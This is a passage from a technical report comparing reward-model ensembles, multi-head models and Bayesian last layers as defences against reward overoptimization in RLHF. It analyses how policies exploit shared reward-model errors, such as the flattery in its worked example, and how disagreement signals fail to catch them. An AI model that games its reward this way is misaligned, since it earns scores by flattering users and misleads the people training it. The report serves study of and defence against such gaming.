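On dialogue, AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by 46.5 points, the full ensemble by 12.5 and the single reward model by 11. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each margin is 5 or 6 points, so the LoRA ensemble's deficit is far too large to be due to chance. On TL;DR, with 100 prompts, the three margins are too close to rank.

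The comparison is indirect because none of the three baselines was tested against another, and win rates against a common opponent don't always predict the result of a direct comparison. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Zhang, Ton and colleagues did try two versions of the LoRA ensemble, one with the nuclear-norm term and one that varied only the seed, and reported the better one for each dataset. The result is the closest thing to a test of LoRA against full ensembles in reinforcement learning, and it favors full ensembles. It is at least a reason to be cautious about assuming that the tie in best-of-200 carries over to PPO.

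### Other ways to make the members differ

*RewardUQ* trains each member with its own Bradley-Terry loss, the centring term from Eisenstein and colleagues, and a penalty for moving away from the member's random starting weights. The penalty is meant to preserve diversity, but an adapter starts with $B = 0$, so it initially has no effect on the backbone. The penalty therefore pulls all the members' features towards the same values, and only the random starting weights of the heads could keep the members different.

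Giving members different data may be more effective. *POETS* (2026) describes an ensemble of policies with LoRA adapters in the last layer. Each training example gets a separate random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For any one member, about 37% of the examples get a weight of zero and the rest count once or more. Removing the random weights made the policies noticeably less diverse. In a reward ensemble, the same scheme would exclude any one wrong label from the training of about a third of the members.

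Raising the rank of all the adapters from 16 to 256 also made the policies in *POETS* more diverse. A higher rank lets each member move further from the shared weights. A higher rank takes more memory, but even at rank 256, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has an eighth as many parameters as the matrix.

Experiments outside language modelling were less encouraging. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) covers hundreds of LoRA models that predict brain activity. Differences in seed, rank, adapted layers or training subset added little diversity, and most of the useful diversity came from using different model architectures. A LoRA ensemble can't do that, because its members share a backbone. The paper also gives a formula for what is at stake. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the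 mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

for n members. With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%. With ρ = 0.9, they reduce it by 8%, and no number of further members could reduce it by more than 10%.

### Using disagreement to choose new labels

Earlier work gave reason to doubt that disagreement between similar members is useful. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving with reward models fine-tuned from one language model. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and using it to choose new pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random.

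Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with three-member LoRA ensembles on Google's Gemma models. They first train a policy on the members' mean reward and save all its responses. They keep the half with the highest reward variance between members, then narrow this to the half they estimate, from gradients, to have the most influence on the policy. GPT-4 rates this quarter from 1 to 5. Because each member has its own reward scale, they convert each rating into the matching fifth of that member's scores. They then train the adapters towards these targets and train the policy again.

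A 13-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies. These are its average scores for policies trained against 2-billion-parameter reward models, where the untrained policy scores 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.58 for harmlessness:

| Reward for training | Helpful | Harmless | Helpful, 20% of labels swapped | Harmless, 20% of labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
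| Three members, standard-deviation penalty | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Three members, variance penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| LoRA ensemble with selected new ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The new ratings helped far more than either penalty. Some of that gain comes from having GPT-4 judge the policy's latest responses. But baselines that received ratings for a random quarter of the responses scored at most 0.69 and 0.61 with the original labels, and dropping either the variance step or the gradient step made the full method worse. Disagreement between adapters therefore seems to carry some information about where the reward is wrong.

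The two penalties did worse than a single reward model with the original labels but better with swapped labels, as expected if conservative rules mainly help when the members are unreliable. But the differences are small, and the variance penalty's helpfulness score was higher with swapped labels than without, so scores probably vary by several hundredths by chance.

### Merging the adapters into one model

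A developer who can't afford several passes per response could average the adapters and run one model. Zhai and colleagues appear to describe exactly this. Their equation for the forward pass averages the members inside each layer:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(W z_{\text{in}} + B_nA_n z_{\text{in}}\right) = \Big(W + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} B_nA_n\Big) z_{\text{in}}$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with one merged weight matrix. A network of such layers produces one feature vector per response, so with a single head all the members would give the same score and their standard deviation would be zero. But the paper's next two equations use a separate reward $r_n$ for each member and take the standard deviation of those rewards. The experiments must have produced different scores, most likely by running the whole network separately with each adapter and combining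 only the final rewards, which is also how Zhang, Ton and colleagues describe the method. Implementing the equation as printed would give a merged model and lose the uncertainty estimate the method depends on.

Merging can still be worthwhile for its own sake, but the adapters need care. The quantity to average is the product $BA$. Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately gives something else, because the product of the averages mixes factors from different members:

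$$\bar B\bar A = \tfrac14\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

Suppose the first adapter passes the first feature through and the second adapter passes the second one:

$$B_1A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

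Compare the average of the products with the product of the averages:

$$\tfrac12(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar B\bar A = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The second result halves each adapter's contribution again and mixes the two features. Averaging the factors can even produce a merged adapter that does nothing. Flipping the sign of both factors leaves an adapter's update unchanged, since $(-B)(-A) = BA$, so two adapters that differ only in this way make the same update, but their factors average to zero.

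The difference between the correct average and the product of averages is $\tfrac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$, which is zero if the members share either factor. The nuclear-norm term keeps the $A$ matrices different, so factor averaging suits the ensembles of Zhai and colleagues particularly badly.

For a reward model the simplest correct method is to add the mean of the products to the backbone's weights, which leaves one model of ordinary size. If the result has to remain an adapter, there are several options:

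- *Open Vision Banana* (2026), on image models, stacks the members' factors into one larger adapter. This is exact, but five adapters of rank 32 become one of rank 160.
- *Latent Merger* (2026) includes a baseline that averages the products and keeps only the r strongest components. The adapter stays small but loses some of the update.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024), on training across many separate clients, averages the factors and adds the missing remainder to the frozen weights. This is exact, and the remaining adapter stays small enough to train further.
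- *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) rotates the adapters' factors into a common orientation before averaging them. This reduces cancellation, but the product still mixes factors from different adapters.

Current practice varies. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) merges two adapters for a model that grades answers. It averages the products and warns against averaging the factors. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalized models, averages the factors by default and uses the exact updates as a check. Developers who merge adapters with a software library should check which method it uses.

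Even a correct merge only approximates the mean of the members' rewards, as with WARM, because it averages weights. The heads also need averaging. The approximation may well be good, since the members share a backbone and the adapters change it only modestly, but the evidence for WARM comes from fully fine-tuned reward models. A developer can check the approximation with the same interpolation test, applied to the members' adapter products and heads. The separate adapters take little disk space, so they are easy to keep for spot checks of disagreement during training.

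## Putting several reward heads on one shared backbone

A multi-head reward model needs only one pass through the backbone, instead of one per member as in a LoRA ensemble. It needs the least compute of the substitutes that still give several scores, but its members differ only in the last layer.

### Building the model

Write $z$ for the backbone's feature vector and $w_i$ for the weights of linear head $i$, so that its reward is $r_i = w_i^\top z$. The steps are:

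1. Take a backbone, either from a fine-tuned language model or from an existing reward model with its head removed.
2. Attach k heads with different random starting weights.
3. Train every head on the Bradley-Terry loss. Joint training also updates the backbone, with the average of the heads' losses. The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only the heads.
4. Combine the k rewards by the mean, the minimum or a penalty for disagreement.

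With a frozen backbone, a developer can compute the features once and store them. Storing 4,096 features per response at 2 bytes each takes 1.6 GB for 100,000 pairs, and training a linear head on them is very fast. But the features must already be useful for judging quality, and *RewardUQ* reports that heads on a frozen backbone do much better if the backbone has already had reward training.

For example, suppose the backbone produces two features, one for how well the response answers the question and one for how much it flatters the user. The two responses in every training pair are equally flattering. Three heads give these features weights of (1, 0.5), (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.3).

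| Response | Features | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a correct answer | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: the same answer with heavy flattery | (2, 3) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| C: a wrong answer that the backbone can't tell from A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

### The mean of linear heads is one linear head

The mean of the heads' rewards is

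$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^\top z = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big)^{\!\top} z = \bar w^\top z$$

So a reward model with the single head $\bar w$ gives exactly the same scores. In the example $\bar w$ is (1, 0.2), which prefers the flattering response B just as the mean does. The multi-head ensemble that Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared with their LoRA ensemble was therefore, under the mean rule, an ordinary reward model at scoring time. Extra linear heads can add something only through a conservative rule. (The mean of nonlinear heads doesn't reduce to one linear head.)

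With few heads, even a conservative rule can penalize disagreement along only a few feature directions. For a response with features $z$, the variance of the scores is $z^\top C z$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. Three weight vectors differ from their mean in at most two directions. With 4,096 features, a policy could therefore change a response's features in the other 4,094 directions and move all three scores equally, leaving their disagreement unchanged. More heads would cover more directions and need little extra memory, since a hundred of them add about 410,000 weights.

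### Errors in the backbone

Responses A and C have the same features, so each head gives them the same score. No rule for combining the heads' scores can separate them, and the heads' disagreement about C is as low as about A. If the features are nearly equal, head $i$'s scores for the two responses differ by at most $\lVert w_i\rVert$ times the distance between the feature vectors.

Heads that share a backbone also share its errors. If the backbone gives a confident but wrong answer a 4 for quality instead of a 1, all three heads overrate the answer by 3 points and still agree perfectly. The heads can differ only in how they weight the backbone's features. In a full ensemble, each member has its own fine-tuned backbone, so one of them may not make the same error. LoRA adapters also change the features, though less.

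### Why heads on frozen features converge

With a frozen backbone, write $\Delta_j$ for the winner's features minus the loser's in pair $j$. The loss for a linear head with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is

$$L(w) = -\sum_j \log\sigma(w^\top\Delta_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

and its matrix of second derivatives is

$$H = \sum_j \sigma'(w^\top\Delta_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^\top + \lambda I$$

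The derivative $\sigma'$ is always positive, so $H$ is positive definite for every $w$. The loss is therefore strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. All heads trained to convergence on the same pairs reach it, whatever their starting weights or data order. In the example, no pair provides information about flattery, so weight decay pulls the second weight to zero in every head. All three heads converge to the same weights, about (1, 0), and their disagreement about B disappears.

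There are three ways to keep the heads different from one another. One is to train each head on its own random sample of the pairs. This makes the heads differ on features that vary within the pairs. But no sample would contain a pair whose responses differ in flattery, so the second weight would still go to zero in every head.

Another way to preserve disagreement between heads is to pull each one towards its own random starting point $w_i^0$, by replacing the decay term with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_i^0\rVert^2$. The second weight then stays at its starting value, which could explain the values of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 in the table. The heads continue to disagree about features that the data don't constrain, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. *RewardUQ* trains its multi-head ensembles with this kind of penalty.

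The remaining option is nonlinear heads, such as small networks with a hidden layer. Their loss isn't convex, so training from different seeds can produce different solutions, but those solutions aren't guaranteed to differ in useful ways.

Joint training changes the features, so the proof no longer applies. But at each step all the heads receive the same features and the same batch, and the loss is still convex in the head weights. Under plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, a step on a convex loss can't move two heads further apart. The differences between jointly trained linear heads therefore come from their random starting weights, and training tends to shrink those differences. This guarantee doesn't strictly hold for the Adam optimizer, because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

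### Three heads against three reward models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested a jointly trained model with three linear heads, using the lowest of the heads' scores as the reward. The policy and reward models were Meta's OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model served as the gold reward model. They used the AlpacaFarm preference data with 25% label noise, ran PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimization, and averaged the results over three seeds.

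With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The multi-head model largely avoided the fall and reached gold scores similar to a full ensemble of three reward models. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the multi-head model performs as well as a full ensemble while using less memory and training time.

One plot compares the multi-head model with the single reward model, and another compares it with the full ensemble. One stated reason for separating them is that the reward scales differ. This justifies separate plots for the proxy scores, but if one gold model scored every policy, all three gold curves could share an axis. Without a common plot, it is hard to see how much the full ensemble improved on the single model, and so how large an improvement the multi-head model had to match.

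The scale of the reward also affects training. More epochs on the Bradley-Terry loss usually widen the gaps between scores, and doubling the gaps makes the same KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward. Ahmed and colleagues trained each member of the full ensemble for three epochs and the multi-head model for one, so the full ensemble may have pushed its policy harder. They plot gold scores against KL divergence, which removes part of this difference.

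Ahmed and colleagues trained the full ensemble for longer because it didn't prevent overoptimization after one epoch. It is reasonable to give each design the number of epochs that suits it, but this also widens the gap in training compute, since the multi-head model trains for one epoch while the ensemble trains three models for three epochs each. It is strange that three heads prevent overoptimization after one epoch when three separately trained models do not, because the heads have less room to differ. The paper suggests that the multi-head design is better at handling features that the data leave underspecified, but it doesn't test this explanation.

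The most useful missing comparison is with a single head on a jointly trained backbone, also trained for one epoch. If the three heads nearly agree, their minimum is close to the score of any one head, and a single-head model would do as well. The paper does not report how much the heads disagreed during PPO. It suggests that three heads may work better than more, because further heads may add more noise than useful diversity.

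The full ensemble may also have been weaker than necessary. Ahmed and colleagues used three members, saying that earlier work found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues found that three did noticeably worse than four. The experiment is fair evidence that a multi-head model trained this way can reduce overoptimization. The claim that it equals a full ensemble depends on two similar curves from one dataset and three seeds.

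### A Bayesian last layer

Instead of training more heads, a developer can calculate the disagreement that a very large number of linear heads would show. Assume that before training, each head weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The Laplace approximation then describes the plausible heads after training by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights $\hat w$, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The matrix $H$ is the one above, evaluated at $\hat w$. If $w$ is drawn from this distribution, the variance of $w^\top z$ is $z^\top H^{-1} z$, so the uncertainty of the reward is

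$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

This is the limit of an ensemble that uses both resampled data and random starting points. Under a quadratic approximation to the loss, in a direction where the pairs contribute curvature $s$ to $H$, resampling the data gives the heads' weights a variance of about $s/(s+\lambda)^2$. Pulling the weights towards starting points drawn from the assumed distribution adds $\lambda/(s+\lambda)^2$. The sum is $1/(s+\lambda)$, the variance in $H^{-1}$ for that direction. Where there are no data, $s$ is zero and all of the variance comes from the starting points.

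Suppose the example has 100 training pairs that each differ by 1 in answer quality, and λ = 1. With a weight of 1 on quality, $\sigma'$ is 0.197, so $H$ has 20.7 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is 0.44 for A and 3.03 for B. Subtracting these uncertainties from the rewards would make the flattering response score clearly worse. The uncertainty for C is also 0.44, because it doesn't reflect errors in the shared features, even with infinitely many heads.

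The calculation needs one forward pass and about $d^2$ multiplications for $d$ features. With 4,096 features, that is 16.8 million multiplications, less than 1% of those a 7-billion-parameter backbone performs for a single token. Storing $H^{-1}$ takes 67 MB at 4 bytes per entry. This method requires no extra heads, and unlike three heads, the matrix captures uncertainty in every direction of feature space. The minimum of three heads drawn from this distribution is $\hat w^\top z - 0.85u$ on average, so subtracting about one $u$ is similarly conservative but doesn't depend on which heads are drawn.

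*RewardUQ* leaves the factor $\sigma'$ out of $H$ to make the matrix easy to update as new pairs arrive. Since $\sigma'$ is at most 0.25, this overstates how much the data reduce uncertainty. In the example, the omission lowers A's uncertainty to 0.20 and leaves B's at about 3.0.

Hahami and colleagues think this design suits their variance penalty, which is exact for normally distributed rewards. But they say the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward model's actual errors. Bradley-Terry training makes that harder because it gives slight and overwhelming preferences the same label. They suggest collecting the judge's confidence in each preference and training on that instead.

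### Uncertainty about one response or about a pair

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, object to estimating uncertainty for any single response. Each ensemble member's reward scale has an arbitrary zero point, so high variance between members may mean only that their zero points differ.

The objection also applies to the formula for $u$. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out of every $\Delta_j$, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about their weights. That uncertainty raises $u$ for every answer to the prompt but is irrelevant to which answer is better. A developer can avoid this by computing the uncertainty of the difference in reward between two answers, $\sqrt{(z_1 - z_2)^\top H^{-1}(z_1 - z_2)}$, which is 3.0 for B against A and zero for C against A.

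### Using it against overoptimization

AdvPO, the method that Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared with a LoRA ensemble, uses an uncertainty of this form in PPO. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward model's error is at most a multiple of the uncertainty plus a constant. They ignore the constant when comparing responses, but in the proof it bounds a term for the backbone that varies between responses, so the uncertainty can leave out errors in the features.

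The matrix that Zhang, Ton and colleagues use also differs from $H$ in that it sums $zz^\top$ over individual responses, whereas $H$ uses the differences within pairs. Suppose both responses in every training pair had a flattery score of 3. The labels would still provide no information about flattery, and $H$ would still give B an uncertainty of 3.03, but their matrix would give only 0.22. Their matrix detects responses unlike those in the training data, which is useful in reinforcement learning, but it can overlook a familiar feature that no comparison tested.

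They first checked whether the uncertainty signals overoptimization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy against a reward model of the same size, with no KL penalty and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. The uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. On TL;DR, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less closely, and using five didn't help.

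They then trained policies on human preferences. The "simple penalty" in the table subtracts the uncertainty from each response's reward, as with an ensemble. The reference answers are good existing answers to the same prompts, such as the ones people preferred in the data.

| Comparison | Dialogue: first won / lost | TL;DR: first won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty against PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
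| Simple penalty against three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO against simple penalty | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |

The simple penalty's leads on dialogue are 6.5 and 8.5 points, with standard errors of about 5.5 and 6, so they may be due to chance. On TL;DR its lead over the ensemble is clear. The two methods in that comparison have roughly the same total number of parameters, which favours one large backbone over three small ones. The comparison doesn't show that a Bayesian last layer matches an ensemble of equally large models, because Zhang, Ton and colleagues didn't train a policy with their ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models.

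AdvPO itself penalizes uncertainty less harshly than a separate penalty for each response would. It finds the single plausible head that gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward relative to the reference answers, and trains the policy using that head's rewards. If one response has +3 on an untested feature and another has −3, separate penalties lower both scores. But changing a single head's weight on that feature lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount, so AdvPO applies no penalty on average.

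Much of AdvPO's advantage on TL;DR seems to come from the reference answers. It beat its own version without them by 57 points, but it beat PPO with them by only 16 points (standard error nearly 10). Adding only the uncertainty estimate would therefore probably give a smaller gain.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to build its matrix, and a developer using somebody else's reward model may not have them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* doesn't need them, because it measures only how far the head's weights would have to move to carry a response across its group's average. If $A_j$ is the response's reward minus the group average and $\bar z$ is the group's average feature vector, that distance is

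$$\Delta_j^{\text{flip}} = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert}$$

The method multiplies the response's effect on the policy by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j^{\text{flip}}$. It sets ε at a chosen quantile of the distances in each batch, so responses with smaller distances get a negative factor, which reverses their update. It treats every direction of change in the head as equally plausible, so it can't distinguish a feature tested by thousands of pairs from one tested by none. Even so, it had the highest win rate by gold score in most tests on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, which compared it with methods including AdvPO and a full ensemble with a variance penalty.

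*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Bayesian last layer to choose which pairs of responses to label. With a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 1,400 labelled pairs, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 pairs, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. The best setting in that run chose strong candidates as rivals, while choosing the most uncertain rival gave 58.7%. Cercola and colleagues also unfroze the last two layers, about 6 million parameters, but the uncertainty estimate covers only the small head. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so they didn't test whether the chosen labels reduce overoptimization.

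Xu and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to use a stronger judge. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids arbitrary offsets. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a nonlinear relative of the Bayesian linear head. When the model is too uncertain about a pair, a language model that reasons before answering compares the responses instead. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, one such judge, DeepSeek-R1, is right 78.9% of the time, while a leading scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters is right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

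Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge improved both accuracy and the trained policies more than sending the same number of random pairs. The judge can correct an error that every head shares, because it doesn't use the reward model's features, but only if the uncertainty estimate flags the pair. To make that more likely, Xu and colleagues apply spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input and is meant to keep unfamiliar responses far from familiar ones in feature space. Their design is slower than a standard multi-head model, since comparing every pair among eight responses takes at least 28 passes instead of eight.

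## Checking how different the members really are

Heads on one backbone share any error in its features, and LoRA adapters inherit many errors from their base model. Separately fine-tuned models can share errors too, because they start from the same pretrained weights. An ensemble helps less when its members' errors are strongly correlated, and a developer can estimate that correlation before relying on the ensemble.

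### What correlated errors cost

Let $e_i$ be the error of member $i$ on a response, meaning its reward minus the true quality, without any offset that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Suppose each of the k errors has mean zero and variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum adds up k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error, the same formula as in the brain-encoding study:

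$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Independent errors would give σ²/k. The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent members approaches 1/ρ as k grows. Correlation between members' errors also limits how hard a developer can optimize. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. The last column of the table shows the n at which five members reach the bound that one model reaches at n = 100.

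| Correlation ρ | Effective number, five members | Limit with unlimited members | Error variance left, five members | n with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 92% | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 60% | about 2,150 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 36% | about 360,000 |

At ρ = 0.9, running five members instead of one allows only 50% more samples. The calculation also assumes that ρ stays the same on the responses the search selects, which is optimistic.

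When ρ is positive, we can write each error as $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_i$ are independent. The common part has variance ρσ², and each member's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the members' own parts. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the common part makes up 83% of the variance of the averaged error. A bonus that every member gives to long answers is part of $c$, so adding members doesn't reduce it.

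Disagreement depends only on the part of the error that each member doesn't share with the others, because subtracting the mean score cancels the shared part $c$. The expected variance of the scores around their mean is (1 − ρ)σ²(k − 1)/k. For five members with σ² = 1, this is 0.08 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.64 at ρ = 0.2, while the variance of the mean error is 0.92 and 0.36, respectively. The ensemble with eight times as much disagreement is therefore more accurate, and close agreement is not evidence that the members are right.

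An ensemble's effective number can rise even as its mean score becomes less accurate. Suppose five members have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and independent random noise with variance 1 is added to each member's scores. The correlation falls to 0.25 and the effective number rises from 1.7 to 2.5, but the variance of the mean error also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only between ensembles whose members are about equally accurate.

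### Correlation of errors on held-out pairs

The simplest check is to run every member on held-out preference pairs with reliable labels and record which pairs each one ranks wrongly. If two members are each wrong on a share q of the pairs, and both are wrong on a share b, their errors have correlation

$$\frac{b - q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Two members with 70% accuracy would both be wrong on 9% of response pairs if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 20%, their errors have a correlation of 0.52. This correlation can't be worked out from their accuracies, since two such members could share anything from none to all of their mistakes. The developer averages the correlation over all pairs of members and puts the average into the formula for the effective number of members. The result applies to votes on rankings and only roughly to errors in the scores.

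Recent measurements come mostly from language models used as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a mean error correlation of 0.206 on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and five judges with that correlation would be equivalent to about two independent ones. The members of a LoRA ensemble, or the heads of a multi-head model, have more in common than separately trained judges do, so their errors are probably more correlated.

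The share of pairs on which every member is wrong is worth measuring separately, because no combining rule can correct these errors and the average correlation doesn't determine how common they are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In many of these errors, the judges labeled texts as contradicting each other when they didn't.

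Wrong labels in the held-out data distort this check. Suppose two members each misrank 10% of pairs, independently of each other, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Both members then appear wrong on most of the mislabelled pairs, and the measured correlation between their errors is 0.53 instead of zero. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a gold reward model also raises the measured correlation. A gold model that shares the members' errors lowers it, because subtracting the gold score from theirs cancels the shared error.

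Afrin and Shihab propose removing the noise by using two judges whose errors are unrelated. The developer subtracts one judge's score from member $i$ and the other judge's score from member $j$, then takes the covariance of the two results. Suitable judges are hard to find. In their tests, two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For mathematics, an exact check of the answer can replace one judge, but open-ended answers have no such check.

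### Disagreement as the policy changes

Held-out pairs usually resemble the training data, but an optimized policy writes responses that don't. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from different pretraining runs. Two of these models had similar held-out accuracy but picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Members can also differ on ordinary text and agree on optimized text, because a policy trained on their mean score gains most from errors they share. Its responses may eventually contain little that the members would score differently.

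A developer should therefore repeat the measurement on responses from policies at several stages of optimization. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and calculated the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of reward models. The correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

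Some of that fall may occur because a policy's five answers to a prompt become more alike as it converges, which makes them harder to rank consistently. Comparing each new response with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt avoids this problem. Subtracting a member's reward for the starting answer from its reward for the new one gives a gain and cancels the member's arbitrary zero point. The spread of these gains across members measures how much they disagree about whether the policy has improved. This spread tends to grow with the gains, so the developer should divide it by the mean gain.

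The early stages of policy training matter as much as the late ones. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on summaries with randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. With a few changes, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence also fell and matched its accuracy again. Translating the summaries from English into other languages had an effect similar to a few word changes, lowering accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% and raising the calibration error from 14.5% to 20.0%. LeVine and colleagues point out that scrambled text is a poor model of what a policy learns to write. But the result suggests that reward models may be least trustworthy on slightly unusual responses, which a developer who checks only the final policy would miss.

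Interpreting the spread requires an outside measure of quality. If quality falls while the spread grows, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only some members make, and conservative aggregation may help. If the spread stays small as quality falls, the members share the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average judgment of four models from different families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K first improved and then declined, while the average judgment kept rising. Different pretraining didn't prevent overoptimization, even though GSM8K answers are easy to check.

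### Whether disagreement predicts error

Conservative rules rely on the ensemble being wrong more often where its members disagree. Members can make different errors without this being true. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances on every response, the spread of the scores on a response is statistically independent of the error of their mean. Wide disagreement then doesn't help identify which responses the ensemble overrates, and penalizing it only adds noise. Disagreement can predict error only if some kinds of response are harder to score than others and the members' scores spread out more on those.

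Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on the TL;DR summarization data. For each member, they copied a whole pretrained model, gave it a new random last layer and fine-tuned the entire network on a random half of the training pairs, counting each pair twice. Their abstract describes members "differing in the initialization of their final layer", which is easy to misread as several heads on one backbone. Eisenstein and colleagues correctly describe the members as sharing a pretrained model, but the members shared only its starting weights. In this report's terms, it was a full ensemble from one pretraining run, whose members could differ more than adapters or heads can.

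To know the true error on each pair, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and used it as an oracle. They sampled new labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained the ensemble on a subset of the relabeled pairs. They measured the error on a pair as the KL divergence between the oracle's prediction and the ensemble's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

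The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. Some improvement with size is expected, because three scores give a very poor estimate of a variance. For normally distributed errors, the relative error of that estimate is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. But the correlation was still weak with 42 members, so imprecise variance estimates can't be the main reason it is weak. Giving members different data raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly.

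Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the most disagreement, up to a total of 4,096. Over five seeds, this worked no better than choosing at random. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one model, and suggest training several pretrained models instead. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

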